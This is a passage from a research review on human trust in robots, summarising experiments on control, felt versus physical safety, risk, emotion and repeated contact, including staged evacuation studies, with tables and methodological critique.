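Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, tested control over information rather than movement. They showed 200 people, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, four videos of about two minutes each, in which a person met a human coach and a robot assistant, shown as an animated figure on a screen. The person had already given the robot access to their activity tracker. The robot told the coach what it had inferred, including that a calendar entry for a date night might indicate "an intimate activity". Viewers imagined being the person coached, so neither their bodies nor their data were at risk.

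In two videos, the robot asked beforehand whether it could use the information, and the person could approve all of it, none of it or individual items. The videos also differed in transparency (whether the robot had explained its inferences to the person in advance) and proactivity (whether it spoke up without the coach asking). Viewers rated their trust in the robot and how appropriately it handled private information from 1 to 7.

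| Asked permission | Explained its inferences | Spoke up unasked | Trust | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 3.96 | 2.77 |
| No | Yes | No | 4.10 | 2.94 |
| Yes | No | No | 4.46 | 4.17 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.81 | 4.75 |

Average trust was about 4.6 for the robots that asked permission and 4.0 for those that did not, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. No two videos differed only in whether the robot asked permission, so other differences between the videos may explain some of the 0.6 points.

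Transparency alone cannot explain the higher trust in the robots that asked permission, because one of those two robots explained its inferences and the other did not, and the same was true of the two that did not ask. Proactivity was balanced in the same way. However, the design cannot rule out an effect of the two in combination, because one robot that asked permission was both transparent and proactive and the other was neither, while each robot that did not ask had only one of these traits. If asking permission had no effect, speaking up unasked would have to raise trust by 0.7 points when the robot had explained itself and lower it by 0.5 when it had not. The drop is believable, since people may resent a robot that speaks up about inferences it never explained, but it is harder to see why speaking up would raise trust by so much when the robot had explained itself.

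Most of the difference is therefore probably due to control, though the exact share is unknown. Viewers' other answers support this. They rated their control over the information at 4.3 and 4.9 when the robot asked permission, and at 2.7 and 2.9 when it did not, and they ranked the robot's request for confirmation as the strongest influence on their judgements. Showing all eight combinations would have established control's share, but Nilgar and colleagues chose four to keep the study manageable.

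In the videos where the robot asked permission, the person always approved. Viewers trusted the robot more because it could have been refused, which fits Schoeller and colleagues' view that available control matters even when nobody uses it. But viewers may also have taken the robot's asking as a sign that it was made to respect people's wishes, which a stop button would not show. The result suggests that control can raise trust in the robot itself, at least when the robot offers it. The viewers had no chance to rely on the robot, so the study leaves open whether they would have shared more with it.

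### Giving up work that the robot does better

Other experiments gave people more of the work to control, and their trust did not rise. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, had 24 people use a hand controller to steer a Franka robot arm in the next room, which they saw only as a picture on a screen. Their task was to keep the end of the arm on a moving target. A computer blended the person's steering with the robot's own:

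commanded position = *a* × robot's position + (1 − *a*) × person's position

The robot's position was always exactly on the target. The researchers compared *a* = 0.2, where the person did most of the steering, with *a* = 0.8, where the robot did most of it.

People trusted the robot more and found the task less demanding when it did most of the steering. The average error fell from 2.16 to 0.83 centimetres, and people rated the robot lower when the error was larger (correlation −0.56). When people did most of the steering, they caused most of the error, so they may have blamed the robot for their own mistakes or seen too little of what it could do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect comfort with good performance rather than trust. They tested only an accurate robot, and one that steered badly would probably have lost trust as it did more of the steering.

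Control over a robot can also mean deciding who does what. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had 24 people build a Lego model with a human assistant and a PR2, a wheeled two-armed robot that fetched parts. Each person worked under three arrangements. In one they assigned all the jobs, in another they chose only their own, and in the third the robot assigned everything. The researchers expected people to like choosing their own jobs best.

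People preferred the robot to assign all the work. They were more willing to work with it again and rated it as understanding them better. The team also assembled the model faster, in 520 seconds compared with 582 when the person was in charge. The robot planned the work in 30 seconds, while the person needed over five minutes, and one participant called planning for three workers "a headache".

People were happier to work with a robot that had more authority, but their trust in it did not reliably change. After each round, they rated 21 statements, including "The robot was trustworthy" and "The robot worker and I trust each other." Ratings differed reliably across the arrangements for nine statements, but not for these two. With 24 people and trust measured by single statements, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change.

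One person who disagreed with the majority wrote that "there is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others wanted the robot to assign the jobs but wanted to be able to override it, for example when they got bored or overwhelmed. When people want control, they may mostly want this option to override. Pepper's nagging took away people's freedom to slow down or move away, while the coaching robot let people veto what it disclosed. The Franka arm and the PR2 took over work that people found difficult, and nothing bad happened. This would explain why losing control lowered trust in some experiments and not in others, but no experiment has yet given the same people a veto and the work in separate conditions.

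People's beliefs about how much they control events, known as their locus of control, may also affect how they use a robot. In *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System*, Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues (2011) tested this with a telepresence robot, which lets someone drive a camera and screen around a distant building. Twenty-four people drove it through an obstacle course with and without software that helped them avoid collisions. With the software they hit fewer obstacles but took longer. Locus of control and gaming experience affected how fast they finished, and Takayama and colleagues report that locus of control and spatial ability mattered more than whether the driver had help.

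This is one of the few experiments with a moving robot to include locus of control, but its result concerns driving speed, which doesn't clearly indicate trust because a driver may go slowly out of distrust or out of care for the people in the building. An effect on speed also doesn't show that locus of control moderates the effect of the software.

### Who people think is in control

A robot that the user does not control may be autonomous or controlled by someone else. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, tested whether this matters by telling 16 people that Pepper was autonomous and 17 that a person was controlling it. In fact, an operator controlled it for both groups. Those told about the operator saw the control room, and the operator came to adjust the robot before each task.

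Pepper asked everyone to show an identity document, feed a friend's cat, play Sudoku and dance. The groups complied at similar rates. Thirteen of the 16 people who believed Pepper was autonomous showed their document, compared with 12 of the 17 who believed somebody was controlling it. Overall, 24 of the 33 filled the cat's bowl, although the liquid Pepper approved came from a bottle labelled "diluted cleaning solution". Fallahi and colleagues point out that people may have thought doing what the robot asked was part of the experiment.

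Participants rated the supposedly autonomous robot as more sincere than the supposedly controlled one, with averages of 6.36 and 5.16, but ratings of the other three aspects of trust (capability, reliability and ethics) did not differ reliably. The sincerity difference had a p-value of 0.038, which would not be significant after the usual correction for running four tests. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed moderate effects on the other ratings.

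The belief also gave nobody any more control, so the experiment is about who runs the robot, not the user's sense of control. The two may be connected. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) reports a survey of 21 young adults at an American university about robots doing household tasks. Involving a third party in programming or operating the robot lowered their sense of control more than letting the robot act autonomously. Letting them program the robot themselves raised it. Whether they would accept a remote operator depended on how far they trusted operators with the task. The participants did not live with a robot, and 18 of the 21 were women, so the result needs testing in a larger and more varied sample. It suggests that a hidden operator is a poor substitute for a user's own control, even if the operator makes the robot safer.

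### Evidence on autonomy and sense of agency

Most experiments on control and robots have not measured trust. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies published between 2011 and early 2024. Fifteen were about human autonomy, the feeling of acting by one's own choice, which researchers mostly measured with questionnaires. The other seven were about the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences, which is close to sense of control.

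Researchers often measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. In the usual test, a person presses a key, hears a tone a moment later, and estimates how much time passed between the two. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they caused the tone themselves than when they did not, an effect called intentional binding. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The review found no study linking this measure to how much people feel in control of a robot doing an everyday task, such as carrying their food.

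Glawe and colleagues grouped the possible influences into exposure to robots, the robot's communication, its adaptiveness, its human likeness, and differences between users. None of these groups showed a clear trend. For example, in two experiments people had a weaker sense of agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone, but in another, watching a robotic hand make a movement like their own strengthened their sense of agency. Pedestrians felt more agency when a delivery robot displayed its own planned path, but less when it displayed the path it predicted they would take, apparently because they felt pressured to follow the prediction.

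In a survey of people who had worked with collaborative robots, respondents reported more autonomy when they could call on help as needed than when help was constant or absent. This fits the idea that people value a veto more than doing everything themselves. Older people followed this pattern, but younger people reported more autonomy when there was no help.

Glawe and colleagues found only three studies that looked at differences between users, and these covered mainly age, gender and education. They recommend also studying personality and people's general orientation towards making their own choices. They excluded robots that need a human operator, such as telepresence robots and arms like the one Pan and colleagues used, which give users the most control. They did not rate the quality of the studies, some of which relied on a single question and most of which were short laboratory sessions.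 Trust was not among the outcomes, so the review can show that robots sometimes change how much in control people feel, but not whether people who feel more in control trust robots more.

### Felt safety and physical safety

A robot's physical safety depends on factors such as its speed, its weight and how close it comes to people, which researchers can measure without asking anyone how they feel. Felt safety can differ from physical safety, because people can feel unsafe around a safe robot or safe around a dangerous one.

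People can feel unsafe next to a robot that poses little danger. When Pepper malfunctioned in the quiz game, it mostly stood still and failed to answer, but felt safety fell to its lowest point. Felt safety hardly changed when Pepper drove at people with an alarm sounding, which was if anything more dangerous. This is partly because the questionnaire includes the robot's reliability, and a person can call a robot unreliable without fearing it. Akalin and colleagues cite 2015 work by Lasota and Shah, in which preventing collisions kept people physically safe but could still leave them feeling less safe. They also cite a 2016 study by Haring and colleagues in which people felt less safe with an android, a robot built to look like a real person, than with a plainer humanoid or a small robot that did not resemble a living thing.

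People can also feel safe when they have little protection. In Miller and colleagues' study, the median volunteer let TIAGo come so close on its second approach that, at its top speed, it would have reached them if the operator had taken a fifth of a second longer to stop it. Some of Akalin and colleagues' volunteers said they felt comfortable because the experimenter could step in if something went wrong. That protection depends on how fast the experimenter can get there, and people using a robot at home would not have it.

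If trust follows felt safety, as the correlation of 0.67 in the quiz game suggests, changes that only make people feel safer may produce overtrust. A softer voice or a friendlier face could raise trust in a heavy robot arm without making it less likely to hit somebody. People may also undertrust a harmless robot because it startles them. A speed limit can reduce the physical risk without correcting this undertrust if nobody tells users about it.

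Control raises the same problem. When Pepper stopped responding, several people pressed the button on their wristbands because they thought it might control the robot, and one pressed it seven times. The wristband only recorded heart and skin data, so the button did nothing to Pepper. If the robot had recovered just after a press, they might have come away feeling in control of it. A working stop button would reduce the physical risk more than this one did, but people might give the same answers about either button on a questionnaire on felt safety or sense of control.

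## Experiments on risk and emotion

Control over a robot, such as a stop button, matters more when the robot's mistakes would be serious. In Mayer and colleagues' model, higher stakes make people rely on a robot less without changing how much they trust it. To test this, researchers need to vary the stakes, ask people how much they trust the robot and observe whether they rely on it. Most experiments on risk have left out at least one of these steps. Experiments on emotion usually change people's feelings by changing the robot, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

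### Sending a robot to a bomb

Timothy Johns, a bomb-disposal specialist in the US Navy, searched a house in Baquba, Iraq, himself instead of sending in a robot. He found two pipe bombs under the stairs, and the device went off as he turned to leave. He later explained that people had already been walking around the house and that the robot was unreliable indoors. It is unclear from his account whether low perceived risk or low trust in the robot influenced him more.

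Yagoda (2013), in *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?*, reports an experiment that varied risk and trust separately. The 329 participants, all recruited from an online work site, read profiles of six ground robots built for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, including the PackBot and the Talon. Each profile had a photograph, the manufacturer's specifications, a risk assessment, and a low, medium or high star rating that supposedly came from experienced operators. The ratings were meant to change how much participants trusted the robots. Some participants read that the risk was high and others that it was low.

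Participants then rated each robot for six tasks. Fifty other online volunteers judged three of the tasks suitable for the robot and three unsuitable. Yagoda added up four ratings, which covered the robot's effectiveness, usefulness and ease of use, and the participant's willingness to use it. The maximum total was apparently 400.

| Star rating | Task suits the robot | Score at low risk | Score at high risk |
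|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 339 | 330 |
| High | No | 259 | 263 |
| Low | Yes | 304 | 267 |
| Low | No | 240 | 156 |

Risk made almost no difference to the scores of highly rated robots. It reduced the scores of low-rated robots by 12 per cent when the task suited them and by 35 per cent when it did not. At high risk, a highly rated robot that was unsuited to the task scored about the same (263) as a low-rated robot that was suited to it (267). In a real operation, such overtrust would be dangerous.

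Yagoda correctly predicted that trust would matter more at high risk. For tasks that did not suit the robot, the gap between high and low star ratings was 19 points at low risk and 107 at high risk. Yagoda concluded that the opposite was true because trust had changed the effect of risk, but that describes the same interaction.

This pattern fits Mayer and colleagues' model, in which more risk changes a decision only when it rises above trust. However, Yagoda did not measure trust after showing people the stars, and the score mixes their opinion of the robot with their willingness to use it. The experiment therefore can't show that risk changed only their willingness. The participants also did not use a robot or face any danger.

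### Money and survival in a virtual maze

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had online volunteers find their way out of a virtual maze twice, choosing each time whether to have a robot guide them. In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus per round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. Their guide was a simulated TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot. In the other, 129 people imagined an emergency in a building and would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. Their TurtleBot had two waving arms and a sign identifying it as an evacuation robot.

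In the first round, 85 per cent of people used the robot when money was at stake, and 70 per cent used it when survival was at stake. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference (p ≈ 0.007). Many of those who refused the robot in the emergency wrote that they would not stake their lives on a machine.

The robot then either went straight to the exit or guided people badly, by wandering before it found the exit or by stopping in a corner. After the first round, people decided whether to use it again. The table covers those who used it in the first round, 30 with good guidance and 60 with poor guidance in each experiment.

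| At stake | Guidance in the first round | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Good | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus | Poor | 70% | 40% |
| Survival | Good | 97% | 90% |
| Survival | Poor | 50% | 35% |

After poor guidance, stated trust was nearly the same in both experiments, but 20 percentage points fewer people used the robot when survival was at stake (p ≈ 0.03). This is roughly what Mayer and colleagues' model predicts, since higher stakes reduced reliance much more than trust.

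The comparison has weaknesses, though. Robinette and colleagues ran the two experiments separately, without randomly assigning people between them, and the robot's appearance and the timer also differed. The survival version may not have felt very dangerous, as some people compared it to trying for a high score in a video game. The researchers also measured trust with a single question that had three options (agree, disagree, or trust was not involved), which would miss a small change.

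### Why people rely on robots they do not trust

Of the 42 people who went back to a poor guide in the bonus experiment, 20 did not say that they trusted it, and 12 of those 20 said they were curious. The stakes were so low that other motives could easily outweigh them. Only about half of the participants said that money was their main motive, while 25 named time and 24 named fun. Some people who did trust the robot even chose to try the maze without it. When survival was at stake, people's choices followed their stated trust more closely, with a correlation of 0.75 in the second round, compared with 0.42 for the bonus.

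Reliance also depends on the alternatives. Robinette and colleagues told participants in the bonus experiment that people typically earned about $1.00 with a good guide, nothing with a bad one and $0.50 on their own. If *p* is the probability that the robot will guide them well, they earn *p* × $1.00 on average by using it, which is more than they would earn alone whenever *p* is above 0.5. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.6 should use the robot, but would hardly call it trustworthy. In a real fire, a person who can't see through the smoke might sensibly follow a robot they trust even less. In Lee and Moray's theory, reliance likewise depends on how operators' trust compares with their self-confidence.

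People may also follow a robot's recommendation because they already agree with it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions, found that people who complied with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Several doubted that a computer could understand morality.

Researchers can rule out prior agreement by having the robot disagree after people have made up their minds. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, did this in a simulation in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians. Participants reversed their judgements when a humanoid robot disagreed with them, although its disagreement was random. They deferred even though the imagined stakes were life and death. But the stakes were the same for everyone, so the experiment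 does not show whether people would have deferred more or less with lower stakes.

### A staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by a team led by Paul Robinette, reports the best-known experiment on robots in emergencies, which took place in a real building with artificial smoke. Georgia Tech described the procedure in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The 42 volunteers, mostly students, did not know what the study was about. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers were reading an article, smoke filled the hallway and set off the alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had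 come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go to the wrong room. The researchers then tested 16 more people with robots that performed even worse. An experimenter had told some of them that the robot had broken down, and the robot pointed others to a dark room blocked by furniture. Of the 42 people, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016).

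Participants relied on the robot and also said they trusted it, according to slides for *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers. The slides also suggest a simpler reason for their behaviour: they were concentrating on the robot, and few of them noticed the exit sign. If so, most of them were not choosing the robot over the marked exit.

*The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 paper, suggests that the danger itself may have made people trust the robot, because people under threat may hand over responsibility to somebody or something else. The argument relies on a contrast between the smoke-filled building, where people followed a faulty robot, and earlier virtual experiments, where they did not. But the real building also had a physical robot and staff nearby. Everybody in it encountered the smoke, so there was no calm group for comparison.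 The participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, and many may not have felt threatened at all.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later virtual experiment in which remote participants followed a robot to a meeting room before an emergency. The robot then offered to lead them to an exit on the right, and some participants also saw a crowd run to the left.

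| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them all the way | Followed a robot that pointed them to the next robot |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

A robot's earlier mistake made only a modest difference to whether people followed it, unless there was a crowd to follow instead. In the smoke-filled building, people were alone and the robot was the only obvious guide, which may explain why its earlier mistakes did not matter.

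None of this shows which people are most likely to follow a robot. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes the influence of people's attitudes towards automation on their decision as still speculative. The staged fire could not have shown it either, because when nearly everyone follows the robot, there is almost no difference in behaviour for a characteristic such as risk propensity to explain.

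### Whether higher stakes favour the machine

In two studies of software, people had to choose between a machine's advice and a human's. Lyons and Stokes (2012) varied the risk for 40 people and found that participants relied on automation more when the risk was higher, but the study did not measure trust. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) describes an experiment in which 126 students chose a route for a military convoy. A map showed where bombs had exploded, and a human intelligence officer on video recommended a different route. Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but they did not trust the map any more or less.

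The two results may not conflict, since one concerns reliance and the other trust. Pearson and colleagues also only measured perceived risk, with one question after the students had chosen a route, so a worrying briefing from the officer could have raised both the students' sense of danger and their respect for him.

Higher stakes should make people rely on a robot more if they think it is the safer option, and less if they think they can do better alone. The maze experiments are consistent with this, since raising the stakes reduced use of a robot that had failed, while nearly everyone went back to one that had worked. Lyons and Stokes' participants may have seen the automated tool as the safer source. An average effect of risk on reliance would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing what people thought of the alternative.

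### Robots that encourage people to take risks

Robots can also change how much risk people take. Hanoch and colleagues (2021) found that people took more risk in a game when a robot encouraged them to. Ren and Belpaeme (2024), in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, repeated the approach and added touch, using Nao, a humanoid robot just under 60 centimetres tall. Their 38 participants played the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, in which every pump earns money but may burst the balloon. Each person played four times in random order: alone, with Nao urging them to keep pumping, with Nao also offering handshakes and high fives, and with Nao sitting on their lap.

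| Condition | Risk-taking score (average pumps on unburst balloons) | Stress index from heartbeats |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 55 | 0.69 |
| Nao talking, no touch | 56 | 0.66 |
| Nao talking, gentle touch | 62 | 0.47 |
| Nao talking, on the lap | 61 | 0.69 |

Encouragement alone had no reliable effect, so Ren and Belpaeme did not replicate Hanoch and colleagues' result. Touch raised risk-taking by about half a standard deviation, but average earnings did not differ reliably across the four conditions.

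Touch did not seem to increase risk-taking by calming people. Gentle touch and having the robot on the lap raised risk-taking by about the same amount, but only gentle touch lowered stress. About 90 per cent of participants said that having Nao on their lap was like holding a baby, which may have been a stressful responsibility. Gentle touch also increased skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while skin conductance in the lap condition did not differ reliably from playing alone.

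To see whether touch has this effect without a robot, Ren and Belpaeme had 36 other people touch a plastic box during the game. Average scores were 59 and 60 with touch and 57 without, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers conclude that the effect of touching the robot is social. This is plausible, but the box did not talk or gesture, and they did not test statistically whether the robot's effect was larger than the box's.

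### Whether trust and risk-taking go together

Ren and Belpaeme measured trust before the game and again after each person's first session with Nao. Trust after the session did not differ reliably between the three robot conditions. But each group had only about 13 people, so the test could reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation.

Ren and Belpaeme did not report the correlation between trust and risk-taking, even though they call the question intriguing and had the data to answer it. They did report that people with more negative attitudes toward robots took less risk (a correlation of −0.57) and trusted Nao less (−0.38). It is tempting to infer that trusting people took more risk, but these two figures allow almost any relation between trust and risk-taking. The possible range is:

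(−0.57 × −0.38) ± √((1 − 0.57²)(1 − 0.38²)) = 0.22 ± 0.76

This runs from −0.54 to 0.98.

Negative attitudes toward robots had a correlation with risk-taking of −0.19 when people played alone, which is not reliably different from zero, but −0.64 when Nao touched them gently. People who disliked robots were therefore not much more cautious in general, but they were less willing to pump more at a robot's request. A high score in this game can mean either that a person likes risk or that they do what the robot wants.

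For *How to achieve human-centered automation*, Legler and Bullinger (2025) had 48 people do a manufacturing task with a heavy-load robot. They varied whether people received feedback, whether they were under time pressure and whether the system failed. People who trusted the robot more behaved less safely around it. Feedback lowered trust and also reduced unsafe behaviour, and in a statistical analysis the lower trust accounted for part of this reduction. A control group continued to have high trust in the robot and disregarded its failures, which Legler and Bullinger see as a tendency toward overtrust.

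The difference between the two studies fits Mayer and colleagues' model. Someone standing too close to a heavy robot is relying on it not to hit them, so trust should matter, whereas someone pumping up a balloon is betting on when it will burst, which Nao cannot affect. A friendly or persistent robot may lead people to take more risk even if they don't expect it to protect them.

### Whether emotion causes trust or follows from it

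Miller and colleagues found that people who were tenser before meeting the robot TIAGo trusted it less, and they assumed that the anxiety came first. Legler and Bullinger instead treated feelings as a possible result of trust, and found no relation between the two. With 48 people, they had a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.4 or more, so a weaker relation could exist.

When the heavy-load robot failed, people felt worse and trusted it less. But the robot's behaviour could have caused both changes, as in Akalin and colleagues' quiz game with Pepper.

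Researchers can avoid this problem by changing people's mood before they meet the robot (mood induction). For example, they could randomly assign people to watch a cheerful or a sad film, then introduce everyone to the same robot. A difference in trust could not then come from anything the robot did. According to the affect-as-information model, the difference should shrink if researchers remind people that the film may have affected their mood. If it did not shrink, the film might have affected trust in some other way, such as by making people less attentive.

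Neither Legler and Bullinger nor Ren and Belpaeme used this method. They changed people's feelings through the robot's failures and touch, which also gave people information about the robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) manipulated the emotion that a four-legged robot displayed, not the user's. The robot fetched foam bricks and counted stock for 30 people. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People then regained 44 per cent of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Because the sad face and the apology came together, it is unclear whether the display of emotion helped.

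Researchers could also test whether trust affects emotion by changing trust, for example with Yagoda's star ratings, and then measuring feelings. If people who read that operators rate a robot highly feel calmer when it approaches, their trust has probably affected their feelings. Lee and See's account of reliance would also allow emotion and trust to affect each other. For example, a nervous user might avoid the robot and so never see evidence that would calm them.

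### Stress, fear and pleasant feelings

The evidence on stress is thin, but most of it suggests little effect on trust. Legler and Bullinger found that time pressure did not change trust in the heavy-load robot. Ren and Belpaeme found no reliable relation between trust in Nao and either heart-rate or skin measures, though with 38 people they could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.4. In Pearson and colleagues' study of software, students who reported a heavier workload trusted the automated map less. But the workload questionnaire had an internal consistency of only 0.49, partly because it asked about physical effort in a task done with a mouse.

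There is less evidence on fear. For the staged fire, Wagner's slides report a noticeable change in confusion and low scores for realism, so the experiment may show how confused people respond to a robot that seems to know the way. A frightened person might follow the robot just as readily, or might run for the door they came in by, as people often do in emergencies.

Pleasant feelings may affect some parts of trust more than others. People said they felt better after gentle touch with Nao than after having it on their lap. With gentle touch, their average rating of its benevolence also rose from 3.0 before the session to 4.8 after it, while their rating of its competence fell from 5.0 to 4.4. Ren and Belpaeme suggest that people found the robot comforting but doubted its judgement because it kept urging them to pump despite the risk of a burst. Average trust across all the questions rose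 only from 4.2 to 4.4, so it does not show the changes in benevolence and competence.

### Combining risk with control or mood

Yagoda varied risk together with the robot's reputation, and Legler and Bullinger varied time pressure together with failures and feedback. Neither experiment varied people's control or mood. Robinette and colleagues point out that a person in an evacuation cannot affect the robot, only choose whether to follow it, so their work differs from studies of operators who can take over.

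A useful experiment would vary the stakes and give only some people a stop button. If Mayer and colleagues' model is right, the button should increase reliance most when the stakes are high.

Detecting a button effect of half a standard deviation takes about 126 people, 63 with the button and 63 without. If the button has an effect of this size at high stakes and none at low stakes, detecting that difference takes about 500 people, 125 in each of four groups. None of the experiments on risk by Yagoda, Robinette, Legler and their colleagues had that many.

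### Danger that researchers cannot create

Researchers cannot ethically put people in serious danger, so every experiment on risk uses a substitute. Robinette and colleagues paid everyone the full bonus in the end, and Ren and Belpaeme did not pay out the winnings from the balloon game. People in a staged emergency might panic and hurt themselves if they believe in the danger, but if they do not, they might behave as they would in any other experiment. Wagner describes how hard it is to find a scenario that convinces participants and satisfies an ethics board. The researchers also have to finish within a few days, before word spreads among students.

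This could bias the results in either direction. People who know that a university would not let them get hurt may follow a robot more readily than they would in a real fire, but they may also have less reason to seek its help.

Virtual reality makes emergencies easier to stage. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a virtual replication of a physical evacuation study. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were all close to the original results. This is good evidence that virtual reality can replace a staged physical evacuation, but the original was also staged, so the match does not show that either study resembles a real fire.

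Researchers can get closer to real risk by not telling people that they are in an experiment. Wagner's slides describe a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door, shortly after they had received security warnings. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. They may have thought a bomb very unlikely, or mentioned it only because an interviewer was asking about security. Even so, a person can be aware of a serious risk and do what a robot asks. The interviews came too late to measure how much the students trusted the robot at the door.

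## Studies of repeated and long-term contact with robots

Most of the people in these experiments met a robot once, for less than an hour. A nurse may meet the same delivery robot hundreds of times. Familiarity could raise her trust, as she relaxes around a machine that has not hurt her. Or, as Kraus's framework predicts, it could make her trust more accurate, even if that means she trusts the robot less.

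"Familiarity" can mean general experience with any robot, such as a robot vacuum cleaner; training, which is instruction or practice with one particular robot; or history, which is a person's record of good and bad results with that robot or earlier machines. A nurse whose delivery robot loses samples every week has a lot of experience and a bad history. If researchers use a questionnaire to ask only whether people have used robots before, they will put her in the same group as a colleague whose robot never fails.

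### General experience with robots

Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, compared people with and without previous experience of interacting with robots. Their 18 participants assembled a toy race car and then took it apart with Baxter, a two-armed factory robot with a screen for a face. Baxter fetched the parts and displayed the instructions. It worked correctly for ten people. For the other eight, it failed to pick up a part, gave wrong instructions, or did both, and then apologised.

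Neither the faults nor previous experience with robots reliably changed how trustworthy people rated the robot. But only five of the 18 participants had never interacted with a robot, so the study could reliably detect a difference between people with and without experience only if it was about one and a half standard deviations or more. After the task, this difference in trust had a p-value of about 0.09, which is weak evidence of a difference and doesn't show that experience has no effect.

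The comparison of faulty and correct robots had another problem. Half of the participants struggled with the car and needed help, and five of the ten who worked with the correct robot thought it had made at least one mistake. When users already see mistakes in a correct robot, adding real faults may not change their opinion much.

People who had never interacted with a robot rated Baxter as more intelligent after the task than experienced people did. This was the only reliable difference among 16 comparisons of how the two groups saw the robot, and chance alone would produce about one. The difference is still plausible, because 11 of the 18 participants said in interviews that they had expected little and were pleasantly surprised, and newcomers said this especially often.

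Sarkar and colleagues also report how ratings changed over the session, but participants gave both their "before" and "after" ratings at the end, so the changes depend on what they remembered thinking 15 minutes earlier. When asked what would make them trust Baxter more, four people said teaching or programming it themselves, and four said demonstration and proof. Both answers are closer to training than to general experience.

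### Good and bad histories

Hafızoğlu and Sen (2018), in *The Effects of Past Experience on Trust in Repeated Human-Agent Teamwork*, deliberately gave participants good or bad past experiences. The participants' partner was a software agent with no body, not a robot.

Participants recruited online played a game in which they and the agent had to transcribe a certain number of spoken words between them. In each round, both players chose how many words to transcribe without knowing the other's choice. Each word cost the player money. The two split a reward if they transcribed enough words together and got nothing if they fell short. In a task of eight words, for example, a player who expected the agent to transcribe three would ideally transcribe five.

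The trustworthy agent did half the work in the first round. After a failed round, it did one word more than half. The untrustworthy agent also started near half but gradually did less, and was more likely to cut back if the person had just done more than their share. After several failures it returned to about half, so that people would see it as selfish rather than broken. Each participant played several games with different agents.

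Hafızoğlu and Sen found that people trusted the next agent more if their partner in earlier games had been trustworthy, and less if it had been untrustworthy. They also found that past experience can affect people's emotional state, skill at the game and expectations, all of which can affect trust. A bad experience may therefore reduce trust partly because people are still annoyed when they meet the next partner, as the affect-as-information model would predict.

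Good experiences with robots raise trust and bad ones lower it, so a study that measures only how much experience people have may find no average effect. Sarkar and colleagues' comparison could have missed an effect for this reason.

People's behaviour in the transcription game is harder to interpret than their ratings. Hafızoğlu and Sen expected that a bad history might either discourage people, so that they transcribed fewer words, or make them cautious, so that they transcribed more. Someone who transcribes six words out of eight may distrust the agent or may want to be sure of the reward.

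Repeated contact can also lower trust within a team. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, had people operate a simulated remotely piloted aircraft with an apparently autonomous teammate that a person was secretly controlling. They report that trust in this teammate fell and was lower in teams that performed badly than in teams that performed moderately or well. Bad results may have reduced trust, but teams that distrusted the agent may also have worked with it less effectively.

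### Fifteen sessions with Pepper

*Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* covers much longer contact with a robot. In a randomised trial at an Israeli rehabilitation centre, stroke patients exercised an impaired arm three times a week for five to seven weeks, in 15 sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Some received instructions and feedback from the humanoid robot Pepper, and others received the same instructions and feedback from a computer. Between December 2019 and October 2020, the researchers held 29 interviews with 16 patients, nine from the robot group and seven from the computer group.

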